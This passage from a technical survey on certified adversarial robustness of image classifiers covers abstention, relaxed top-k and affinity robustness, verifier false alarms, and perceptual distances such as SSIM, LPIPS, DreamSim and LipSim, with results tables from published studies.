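A local bound could also reduce rejections, since the steepest changes found near the test images averaged only 3.7. Leino and colleagues still prefer the global bound because the program computes it once for all images. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way took 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. They also prove that, for any finite set of images, a global bound can in principle certify as many as local bounds do. The proof uses an idea similar to the cones of Huster and colleagues, and again it does not show that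 training can find a function that achieves this.

A network's confidence can play the same role as the abstain output. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires two close inputs to have the same label if the network is highly confident about at least one of them, which amounts to robustness at every high-confidence input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also tests a weaker version, which applies only if the network is confident about both. If we count every low-confidence answer as a rejection, this weaker version is the definition of global robustness above. A network also satisfies it trivially if no input reaches the required confidence. Lower thresholds cover more inputs but take more work to verify. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the verifier had to split the input space 2,838 times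 for a threshold of 99% and 168,798 times for 60%.

### Abstaining without a Lipschitz bound

The abstain score is useless if the Lipschitz bound is huge. In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) studied what abstention can achieve in that case. A network's features are the numbers in its last layer, which a simple classifier uses to pick the label. In their model, an invisible change to an image can move its features any distance, but only along a random line or within a random low-dimensional subspace.

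If a classifier never abstains, this attacker provably succeeds with a probability of nearly 1/2 or more on almost every example from at least one class, however well separated the classes are. Changing the classifier's boundary to protect that class makes another vulnerable. The proof uses a very large ball around all the features. At least one class fills no more than half of this ball, so moving far enough in a random direction leads out of that class about half the time.

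A classifier that can abstain does much better. The one that Balcan and colleagues propose finds the training example with the closest features and gives its label if the distance is below a threshold τ. Otherwise it abstains. The attacker now has to hit a small ball around a training example with the wrong label, and a random line in many dimensions almost always misses. If the nearest such example is at distance r, there are m training examples and each has n features, then

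probability of a successful attack ≤ m · (τ/r)^(n−1).

With 50,000 training examples, 512 features and r = 2τ, this is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁹.

The distances were less favourable in their experiment on CIFAR-10. They used 512 features from a network trained to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. For 5.7% of the test images, the closest training example had a wrong label. The attack moved each image's features along one random line.

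| Classifier | Wrong label under attack | Unaltered images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, never abstains | 100% | 0% |
| Nearest example, τ = 2 | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| The same, without conflicting examples | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| The same, τ = 3 | 2.8% | 10.6% |

The last two rows show results after removing training examples that are closer than τ to an example with a different label. To choose between such settings, Balcan and colleagues add the error rate under attack to c times the rejection rate, where c is the weight of a rejection relative to an error. With these figures, the third row is better than the fourth if c is above about 0.27.

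These results are not evidence that the network is robust to pixel changes, because the experiment moved the features directly and the guarantee requires the attacker's subspace to have far fewer dimensions than the feature space. A CIFAR-10 image has more pixel values than this network has features, so small changes to the image could in principle move the features in all 512 directions. Balcan and colleagues call their model an abstraction and agree that no defence works against an attacker who can move the features anywhere. Even in their model, the attacker can force a rejection for any image by moving its features far from all training examples.

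### Images with more than one defensible label

Some rejections are avoidable because the labels overlap. EuroSAT is a dataset of satellite images, each with one of ten labels such as "highway", "river" or "annual crop". Many "highway" images show a road through fields, so "annual crop" would also be a reasonable answer. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, found that a standard network with an abstain output rejected 39% of the highway images in the test set.

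They let the network answer with a small set of labels. Let the top-k set be the k classes with the highest scores. It may seem natural to require that this set stay the same within ε for a fixed k, but for k = 2 that is not weaker than ordinary robustness. If the scores are 6.0, 3.0 and 2.9 and each can change by up to 0.5, the top label is safe but the second and third can swap places. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness: for some k from 1 to K, the top-k set is the same at every input within ε of x. With K = 1 this is ordinary robustness, and a larger K only makes it easier to satisfy. (Their formula allows a different k for each altered image, but their certificate uses one k for all of them.)

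The certificate compares the k highest-scoring classes with the rest. For each k, the program takes the lead of every class in this set over every class outside it and subtracts the most that this lead can change within ε, according to its Lipschitz bound. If all the results are positive for some k, no change within ε can bring an outside class into that set. Suppose an image has scores of 5.0 for "highway", 4.6 for "annual crop" and 1.0 for "forest", with all others lower, and a lead can change by at most 1. The test fails for k = 1 because "highway" leads "annual crop" by only 0.4. It succeeds for k = 2 because both classes lead "forest" by at least 3.6. The network can therefore answer "highway or annual crop", and no change within ε can add "forest" to this answer.

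The halfway-point argument also works for sets of labels. If the network certifies its answers at radius ε/2 and accepts two images at most ε apart, both answers are top-k sets of the image halfway between them. One answer therefore contains the other, so they share at least one label.

Affinity robustness adds a restriction on which labels may appear together, using permitted groups, called affinity sets, that are chosen in advance. The top-k set must again stay the same within ε for some k, and it must fit inside one of these groups. If every group contains a single label, this is ordinary robustness. For EuroSAT, Leino and Fredrikson allowed any label to appear with "highway" and "river". A second version also allowed "annual crop" with "permanent crop". For CIFAR-100, they used the dataset's 20 superclasses, each with five related labels, as the affinity sets.

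The table shows their results for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. An image counts as certified if the network certifies a set that contains the true label. The last column uses the same relaxed standard of correctness for unaltered images but does not require a certificate.

| Dataset | Requirement | Certified | Rejected | Correct without certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Standard | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% |
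| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% |
| EuroSAT | Highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT | Highway, river and crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 22.4% | 63.9% | 34.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |

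Some of the gain in certified accuracy comes from easier scoring. If the network can certify several sets for an image, Leino and Fredrikson count the largest one, which is the most likely to contain the true label. An image with a certified but wrong top label can therefore count as a success.

Rejecting fewer images is also not always an improvement. Some images are neither rejected nor counted as certified, because the network certified a set of labels that doesn't include the true one. On EuroSAT, the share of these images fell from 4.7% to 1.9% with the top-3 requirement. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it rose from 13.7% to 27.6% with the top-5 requirement. Most of the Tiny-ImageNet images that the network no longer rejected got a wrong answer.

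Some evidence suggests that the relaxed goal also helps training. On CIFAR-100, the top-5 network certified a single label for 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected, though it may have lost such certificates on other images. Training with permitted groups had a clearer effect. Of the images that the top-5 network certified, 22% had a set of labels from more than one superclass. Rejecting these images too would bring its rejection rate to about 66%, but the network trained with the superclasses rejected only 59.9%.

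### False alarms from a verifier

Affinity sets apply to whole classes, but some images are ambiguous even if their classes are usually distinct. A sloppy handwritten 7 can look like a 1. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an oracle, ideally a human expert, assign each image a set of acceptable labels. A verifier may then find an altered image that changes the network's label. This finding is a false alarm if the oracle accepts the new label for the altered image.

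People would take too long to judge every image, so Afzal and colleagues replaced the expert with a vote among other networks, nine for handwritten digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted a label as acceptable if about 30% of these networks chose it. They report that 6.9% of the verifier's findings on digits and 1.95% on CIFAR-10 were false alarms. These figures match only the first network and radius in their results for each dataset. Over all the networks and radii they tested, the rates calculated from their counts are 5.7% and 3.4%.

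They then checked the findings for the first digit network by hand. Of the 48 findings that the vote had called false alarms, 13 were genuine errors, and 44 of the other 647 were false alarms. This makes 79 false alarms, more than half of which the vote had missed. They are 11.4% of the 695 findings, although the paper gives 12.86%.

Afzal and colleagues also changed the condition itself, so that the network's top label may be any label that the vote accepts for the original image. Unlike affinity robustness, this condition lets the set of top-scoring labels change. False alarms on the first digit network fell to 3.2% of findings, but the number of images that the verifier proved robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. For most of the other images, the verifier still found a change that led to an unacceptable label. Ambiguous digits therefore explain little of this network's lack of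 robustness.

### Who decides which labels may be confused

The permitted groups are easiest to choose if the labels have a natural order. Leino and Fredrikson also tested affinity robustness on a task from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has five steering commands, from "hard left" to "hard right". The test allowed only neighbouring commands to be grouped, so a small change in the input could not switch the command from a left turn to a right turn.

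The choice is less obvious for satellite images. Leino and Fredrikson selected "highway" and "river" after looking at test images that the standard network had rejected, which may make the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new images. The choice also depends on the application, since confusing a river with a highway may not matter in a rough survey of land use but would in a map of flood risk. A certificate for the set "highway or river" does not establish which of the two labels is correct, so the user would have to determine that another way.

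## Which distance between images matches the similarity people see?

No known distance between images matches human judgments of similarity for all purposes. Every condition so far contains a distance between images, and almost every certificate measures it in pixel values. Pixel distances don't match human judgments even in some simple cases. Distances computed by a neural network match them better, but they also have adversarial examples.

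### Where pixel distances go wrong

Suppose a 32 × 32 image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting the stripes by one pixel leaves the image looking the same, but turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. With three colour channels and values from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance between the two images is √3,072 ≈ 55.4, the largest possible for images of this size. A plain grey square is only 27.7 from the original, although it looks much less like it.

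The error is smaller for photographs but still large. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows 32 × 32 photographs of a dog and a horse before and after a rotation and shift. The changes look minor, but they made a network label the dog a cat and the horse a truck. Each altered photograph is at least 15.8 from its original in ℓ2 distance. That is more than 30 times the radius of 0.5 that RobustBench uses, so a certificate for that radius doesn't cover the change.

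Pixel distances also put some images with different labels close together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists close pairs of MNIST digits with different labels, including a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Fading the 7 from white on black to light grey (0.8) on dark grey (0.2) changes each of the 784 values by 0.2, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 × √784 = 5.6. The faded 7 is still obviously a 7, but it is farther from the original than the 9 is. The ℓ∞ distance gets this case right, with 0.2 for the fading and 0.996 for the 7 and the 9. It gets the stripes wrong, since it puts the shifted copy at 1, the largest possible value.

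In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that is robust at this radius must call the pineapple a goldfinch. If it isn't robust at this radius, a change no more visible than the noise might fool it.

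### What people see within a fixed distance

Sharif and colleagues tested with 399 people whether a small pixel distance between two images guarantees that people see the same thing in both. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. The study used labels rather than similarity ratings because images can be similar in many ways, but if people label an image and its altered copy differently, the two are not similar in the sense that matters for classification. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well.

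The table gives the share of correct answers. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.

| Images and distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ0 of 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the top right figure, a researcher edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels. People almost always gave the wrong digit and were nearly as confident as they were with the unaltered digits. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm chose changes that damage the structure of the picture. People's confidence fell sharply, so many of them may have been guessing rather than seeing a different object.

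The ℓ2 row is the clearest evidence against a fixed radius. Every altered image was exactly 6 from its original, yet people recognized most images of one kind and little more than half of the other, so no choice of ε can separate the two kinds. But these radii are larger than usual. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's ℓ2 limit, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times its ℓ∞ limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller radii. However, a smaller radius also excludes more of the changes that people hardly notice, such as small shifts.

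### Certificates that guarantee a mistake

Tramèr and colleagues studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples. These are images altered so that the true label changes but the classifier's label stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

Their program started with an MNIST test digit and looked for a similar training digit with a different label, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then moved every pixel of the test digit towards the training digit by at most ε. They made 100 altered digits this way for each radius, and one of the researchers altered 50 random test digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label, which never happened with an unaltered digit.

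| ℓ∞ radius | Label changed, by program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Another version of the program instead limited how many pixels it could change. It succeeded on 55% of digits, and the successful alterations changed about 26 pixels on average.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 examples for that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. Any network that keeps the original label would get about the same results, because the raters had changed their label for 37% of the program's examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

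The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it relies on the assumption that the true label stays the same within a distance of 0.4. This assumption is false for 88% of the 50 digits altered by hand, so a certified accuracy above 12% on those digits must include certificates that guarantee a mistake.

A simple rule shows how a classifier can be robust at such a large radius. Suppose the original digit is purely black and white, and every pixel value changes by less than 0.5. Turning every pixel above 0.5 white and the rest black then restores the original exactly. A network that has learned something like this rule discards a new stroke of brightness 0.4, even if people read it as part of a different digit. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so the rule almost works for them, but it would destroy most photographs.

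Training for robustness increased the disagreement with people. On the examples that had changed the raters' labels at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the raters 51% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at a radius of 0.3 agreed 16% of the time. Networks trained at smaller radii also agreed with them less often than the ordinary one. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

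The problem is smaller for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggested that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label. It would grow with the radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, although some researchers had already tried to train networks that are robust at that radius.

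### Comparing structure, position and features

Researchers have proposed many other ways to measure how similar two images look. Four of them show the main options.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of two images. Let m and m′ be the average brightness of the two windows, v and v′ the variances of their pixel values, and c the covariance, which is large if the same places are bright in both. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero,

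SSIM = 2mm′ / (m² + m′²) × 2c / (v + v′).

SSIM averages the scores of all windows, and identical images score 1. If a window is half white and half black, the fading described above gives 0.88, so SSIM rates the faded digit as similar to the original. But the shifted stripes get −1, the lowest possible score, because every bright place has become dark. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can also rate photographs as too different or too similar. The horse and its slightly moved copy scored only 0.36, while photographs of two different animals scored 0.89. One of those two photographs and a noisy copy of it scored lower, at 0.77.

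The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange one image's brightness into the other's, as if it were sand, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. If both images have a total brightness of 1, shifting an image by one pixel gives a distance of at most 1, however fine its texture, while moving everything across a 32-pixel-wide image gives about 31. This fixes the worst error of ℓ2, but it still assigns too small a distance to small edits. Suppose a digit consists of 100 white pixels and moving five of them by four positions turns it into another digit. The distance between the two digits is 5 × 4 / 100 = 0.2, a fifth of the distance from shifting the whole digit by one pixel.

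LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares what a neural network computes from the two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, feed both images into a network such as AlexNet and record its outputs, called features, at several layers. At each position in a layer, the features form a list of numbers, which they scale to length 1. If y and y′ are the scaled lists for the two images and w is a list of weights, then

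LPIPS = the sum over layers of the average over positions of |w · (y − y′)|²,

where the weights multiply the differences one by one. The weights can all be 1, or training can fit them to human judgments.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgments to test distances between images. Each person saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Guessing would match 50% of the judgments. The ℓ2 distance matched 63.2%, SSIM 63.1%, and the features of three networks trained only to label images between 67.0% and 68.9%. People matched each other 73.9% of the time. A distance that always picked the version most people preferred would exceed this figure. If four of five people prefer one version, picking it matches 80% of the judgments, while one person drawn at random matches another 68% of the time.

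*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) compares whole images. It joins the features of three large networks into one vector per image. Two of the networks, CLIP and OpenCLIP, learned to match images with captions, and the third, DINO, learned from images without labels. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

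Fu and colleagues created DreamSim by adjusting the networks to fit human choices. An image generator made 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set from a single description such as "an image of a" followed by a category. People chose which of two pictures was more like the third. The researchers kept the 20,019 sets with at least six votes, all in agreement, as the NIGHTS dataset. On its test portion, DreamSim matched people's choices 96.16% of the time.

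That figure is not directly comparable with those for LPIPS, because NIGHTS leaves out the sets on which people disagreed. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamSim matched 73.1% of human judgments on the older patches, where many judgments are close. Neither the LPIPS paper nor the DreamSim paper tested the Wasserstein distance against its human judgments.

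### Distances that a detour can shorten

The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour never shortens a distance, holds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and for the Wasserstein distance between images with the same total brightness. It fails for the other three. For example, two patches with the same brightness and contrast but unrelated patterns have an SSIM of 0, so their distance under 1 − SSIM is 1. The average of the two patches has an SSIM of 2/3 with each of them, so the detour through the average has length 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is shorter than the direct distance.

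DreamSim also violates the triangle inequality. Its distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two images' feature vectors, so vectors at right angles are a distance of 1 apart. A vector halfway between them is at 45° to each, at a distance of 1 − cos 45° ≈ 0.29. Going through it therefore gives a total of about 0.59, which is less than the direct distance. LPIPS violates the inequality because it squares the differences between features.

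The basic Lipschitz certificate doesn't need the triangle inequality, because it never adds distances. But a global Lipschitz condition with DreamSim distance is far too strict. Suppose we go from one image to another in 90 small steps, each of which turns the features by 1°, for a total of 90°. The DreamSim distances between successive images add up to only 0.014, and if we divide the same turn into more steps, the sum gets as close to zero as we like. The scores can change by at most L times this sum, so only a constant classifier satisfies the condition, whatever L is, just as with a Lipschitz condition on labels.

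The argument behind the cones of Huster and colleagues also fails, because it relies on the distance from an image to a fixed example being 1-Lipschitz. This is normally true, but with the angles above, moving an image by 0.29 can change its distance to an example from 1 to 0.29, a change of 0.71.

Taking the square root makes both learned distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Croce and colleagues point out that this holds for √(1 − cosine) because it is proportional to the straight-line distance between the lists after scaling them to length 1. The square root of LPIPS is also a straight-line distance, between weighted lists. Taking the square root doesn't change which of two images is closer, so the distances agree with people as well as before. They are still not strictly metrics, because two different images can have identical features and so a distance of zero. A Lipschitz condition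 then requires the classifier to give both images the same scores, even if people see two different objects.

### Attacking the distance

LPIPS and DreamSim measure similarity with neural networks, which can be sensitive to changes people can't see. A robustness condition that relies on them is therefore exposed to the same weakness it is meant to rule out in the classifier. For example, it allows the classifier to label two indistinguishable images differently if their DreamSim distance is large. It may also force the classifier to give images of two different objects the same label if that distance is small.

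*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) showed that small changes to an image can easily fool DreamSim. It altered only the reference image in sets of three from NIGHTS, to make DreamSim choose the wrong one of the other two. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.16% to 46.27%, which is worse than guessing. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image, alters each value by a third of one brightness step. With a radius of 2, agreement fell to 0.93%. In another test, changes within a radius of 1 moved photographs about 0.6 from their originals in DreamSim, a distance typical of images with clearly different content.

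Their alternative, LipSim, guarantees that altering an image by t in ℓ2 changes its LipSim distance to any fixed image by at most t. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network, built from constrained layers like those described earlier, to imitate DreamSim's features, then adjusted it on NIGHTS. The last step scales each list of features down to length 1, which never increases the distance between two lists of length at least 1. The method abstains if a list is shorter, but this never happened on NIGHTS. The LipSim distance is again 1 minus the cosine. For lists of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, so changing one list by some amount in ℓ2 changes the LipSim distance by at most that amount.

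The certificate for a choice between two images follows from the same fact. Let f be the features, x the reference image, and x₀ and x₁ the two candidates. The difference between the distances d(x, x₀) and d(x, x₁) is the sum of the products of the entries of f(x) and f(x₁) − f(x₀). Altering x by t can change this sum by at most t times the length of f(x₁) − f(x₀). The choice is therefore safe below

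certified radius = |d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / |f(x₀) − f(x₁)|.

If the distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and the candidates' features are 0.5 apart, the certified radius is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The general formula, margin / (√2 · L), would give only 0.05, because it must also hold for candidates whose features point in opposite directions.

The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. The table shows how often each distance agreed with people on NIGHTS, and how often that agreement was certified at each of three ℓ2 radii. The training margin is the lead required for the correct candidate during training.

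| Distance | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | – | – | – |
| LipSim, training margin 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| LipSim, training margin 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

LipSim also did worse than DreamSim at recognizing objects. When Ghazanfari and colleagues labelled photographs from ten ImageNet classes by their ten nearest neighbours, the labels were correct 99.0% of the time with DreamSim and 85.3% with LipSim.

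LipSim's certificates are probably conservative. Under attack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, LipSim still agreed with people 82.9% of the time, although the version with the same accuracy on unaltered images had certificates for only 11.2% of cases at the smaller radius of 0.42. But agreement depends on the attack used. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, it was 75.3% under one standard attack and 15.2% under a stronger one from AutoAttack.

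LipSim avoids the circularity by relying on pixel distance again. Because its network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, a tiny change in pixels always produces a tiny change in features, even if it alters the true label. A classifier whose scores have Lipschitz constant L with respect to these features also has a constant of at most L in ℓ2. The perceptual condition is therefore stricter than the global pixel condition, and it also limits how much scores can differ between any two images that are far apart in pixels but close in features.

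An earlier approach certified perceptual distances by averaging over random noise. Its proof relies on the triangle inequality. Ghazanfari and colleagues write that perceptual distances satisfy only an approximate version of this inequality, which makes the bound too loose.

### Distances from adversarially trained networks

Croce and colleagues gave up the guarantee and got much better results under attack. They trained CLIP further on ImageNet photographs attacked with changes of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞. One training method, FARE, keeps the features of the attacked photograph close to those the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. The other, TeCoA, trains the network to match the attacked photograph with the name of its class. The distance is again based on the cosine between two lists of features.

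They tested the distances on NIGHTS and in a detector of pornographic images, which is a nearest-neighbour classifier with 1,500 labelled images. The attacker tries to make an unsafe image pass as safe with changes of up to 8/255, and knows the network but not the labelled images. Each cell in the table gives the number for unaltered images first, then the number for attacked ones.

| Distance | Agreement with people on NIGHTS | Unsafe images detected |
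|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% / 0.5% | 95.6% / 5.4% |
| LipSim, training margin 0.5 | 85.1% / 32.8% | 65.8% / 26.2% |
| Original CLIP | 87.2% / 0.0% | 91.6% / 4.2% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% / 74.3% | 92.2% / 75.0% |
| CLIP with FARE, adjusted on NIGHTS | 95.3% / 85.6% | 85.0% / 78.8% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% / 81.9% | 79.0% / 70.4% |

Adversarial training raised CLIP's agreement with people here, even though the training used no human similarity judgments. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry no meaning for people. DINO also improved slightly, from 90.2% to 90.9%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and these networks did lose accuracy when used as ordinary classifiers, so the benefit is specific to measuring similarity.

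These distances have no certificates, so a better attack could still break them. They are also less robust on the older dataset of distorted patches, where CLIP with TeCoA matched 74.1% of people's judgments without an attack but only 26.8% under attack, below the 50% expected from guessing. If a Lipschitz condition uses one of these distances, the distance between two nearly identical images can still be wrong, though an attacker needs a larger change to cause the error.

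### Can one distance serve every task?

The CLIP results suggest that better agreement with people on one dataset can come with worse results on another task. TeCoA agreed with people more than FARE did on NIGHTS, but it detected fewer unsafe images. Adjusting the FARE network to NIGHTS raised its agreement with people there but lowered its detection of unaltered unsafe images from 92.2% to 85.0%. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found with LPIPS that retraining a whole network on judgments of artificial distortions improved its results on those distortions but worsened them on the output of real image-processing programs.

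People's judgments of similarity depend on what they attend to. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The red square has to be closer if the task is to name colours, and the blue circle if the task is to name shapes, so no single distance can suit both tasks. This is why Dwork and colleagues wanted a separate distance for each decision, such as lending.

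Similarity judgments also may not show where labels change. All three pictures in a NIGHTS set come from the same description, so DreamSim's 96% measures how well it compares poses, colours and layouts within a category, not whether it always places a cat closer to another cat than to a dog.

Tramèr and colleagues formalise this dependence on the task in a theorem. They call a distance aligned with a task if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. With an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier with one stored example of each class would solve the task perfectly. Conversely, a perfect classifier defines an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if it gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the task, and anyone who had one would not need a Lipschitz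 condition to make a classifier robust.

They conclude that aiming for robustness in pixel distances may be futile as a defence against arbitrary adversarial examples. This is plausible for arbitrary changes, but a robustness test at a fixed radius ε only needs the true label to stay the same within ε of real images. That condition is much weaker than alignment, and a small ℓ∞ radius meets it for most photographs. The test is valid within that radius, but it leaves out shifts, rotations and other changes that are large in pixel distance but don't stop people from recognising the image.

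We can cover more cases by testing several kinds of change. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that no single, easily defined kind is likely to represent what a classifier meets in use, and mentions attacks with stickers and fake eyeglasses that are hard to describe mathematically. Sharif and colleagues warn that combining distances doesn't automatically remove their errors. If we count two images as similar when either of two distances is small, we accept every pair that either one wrongly rates as close. If we require both distances to be small, we still exclude every harmless change that either one rates as large. Sharif and colleagues recommend also testing with people, at least until better measures exist.

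## Are images with different labels far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist?

In each of four standard datasets, images with different labels are far enough apart for a classifier to be correct and robust on every image in the dataset. Nobody knows whether the same is true of all the other images a classifier may be given. Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data.

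### The gap between labels

If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are no more than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Perfect robust accuracy at radius ε therefore requires any two inputs with different true labels to be more than 2ε apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between differently labelled images in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes).

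| Dataset | Usual attack radius ε | Two training images | A test and a training image | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column is half the smallest distance between two training images. It is larger than ε in every dataset, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet.

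Yang and colleagues first removed three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN: two copies of one picture, labelled 1 and 5, and a very noisy picture. They also removed three pairs of duplicates from Restricted ImageNet, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between differently labelled images would be zero, so neither dataset would be r-separated for any r above zero.

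### Why a gap is enough

Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists for any r-separated data. Here a class means every image that could carry the label, not only those in a dataset. Their classifier scores each class at an image x by the distance from x to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score.

1. By the triangle inequality, moving from x to x′ changes the distance to any class by at most |x − x′|. Each score therefore changes by at most |x − x′|/r, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r.
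2. A real image is at distance 0 from its own class, so the score of its true class is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away and scores at least 2.
3. After a change of size t, the true class scores at most t/r and every other class at least 2 − t/r. If t is less than r, the first number is below 1 and the second above 1, so the label stays correct.

For CIFAR-10, r = 0.106 gives a Lipschitz constant of about 9.4. Suppose that the closest differently labelled pair is a cat and a dog, exactly 0.212 apart, and that an attacker alters the cat:

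| Size of the change | Highest possible "cat" score | Lowest possible "dog" score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.031 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.100 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 0.106 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows a small flaw in the theorem, which states that the classifier is robust at a radius of exactly r. The scores can tie at that radius, so the guarantee holds only for radii smaller than r.

These scores satisfy the global Lipschitz condition with the same constant as the local one, because step 1 holds for any two images, however far apart. Yang and colleagues call the scores locally Lipschitz, and UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, a blog post about the paper, describes a global condition as too strict. For the question of existence, though, the two conditions are equivalent. If any classifier has perfect robust accuracy at radius r, then by the halfway-point argument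 the classes are at least 2r apart, and the construction gives globally Lipschitz scores that are robust at every smaller radius.

The local condition allows more score functions than the global one. Steps 2 and 3 require only the fixed-centre condition within r of each real image, and a trained network can meet this condition even if its global Lipschitz constant is very large.

### A distribution where accuracy costs robustness

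*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the conflict between accuracy and robustness may be inherent in the data. In its example, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the d other features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η is tiny.

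Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes a classifier that relies on the average mislabel almost every input.

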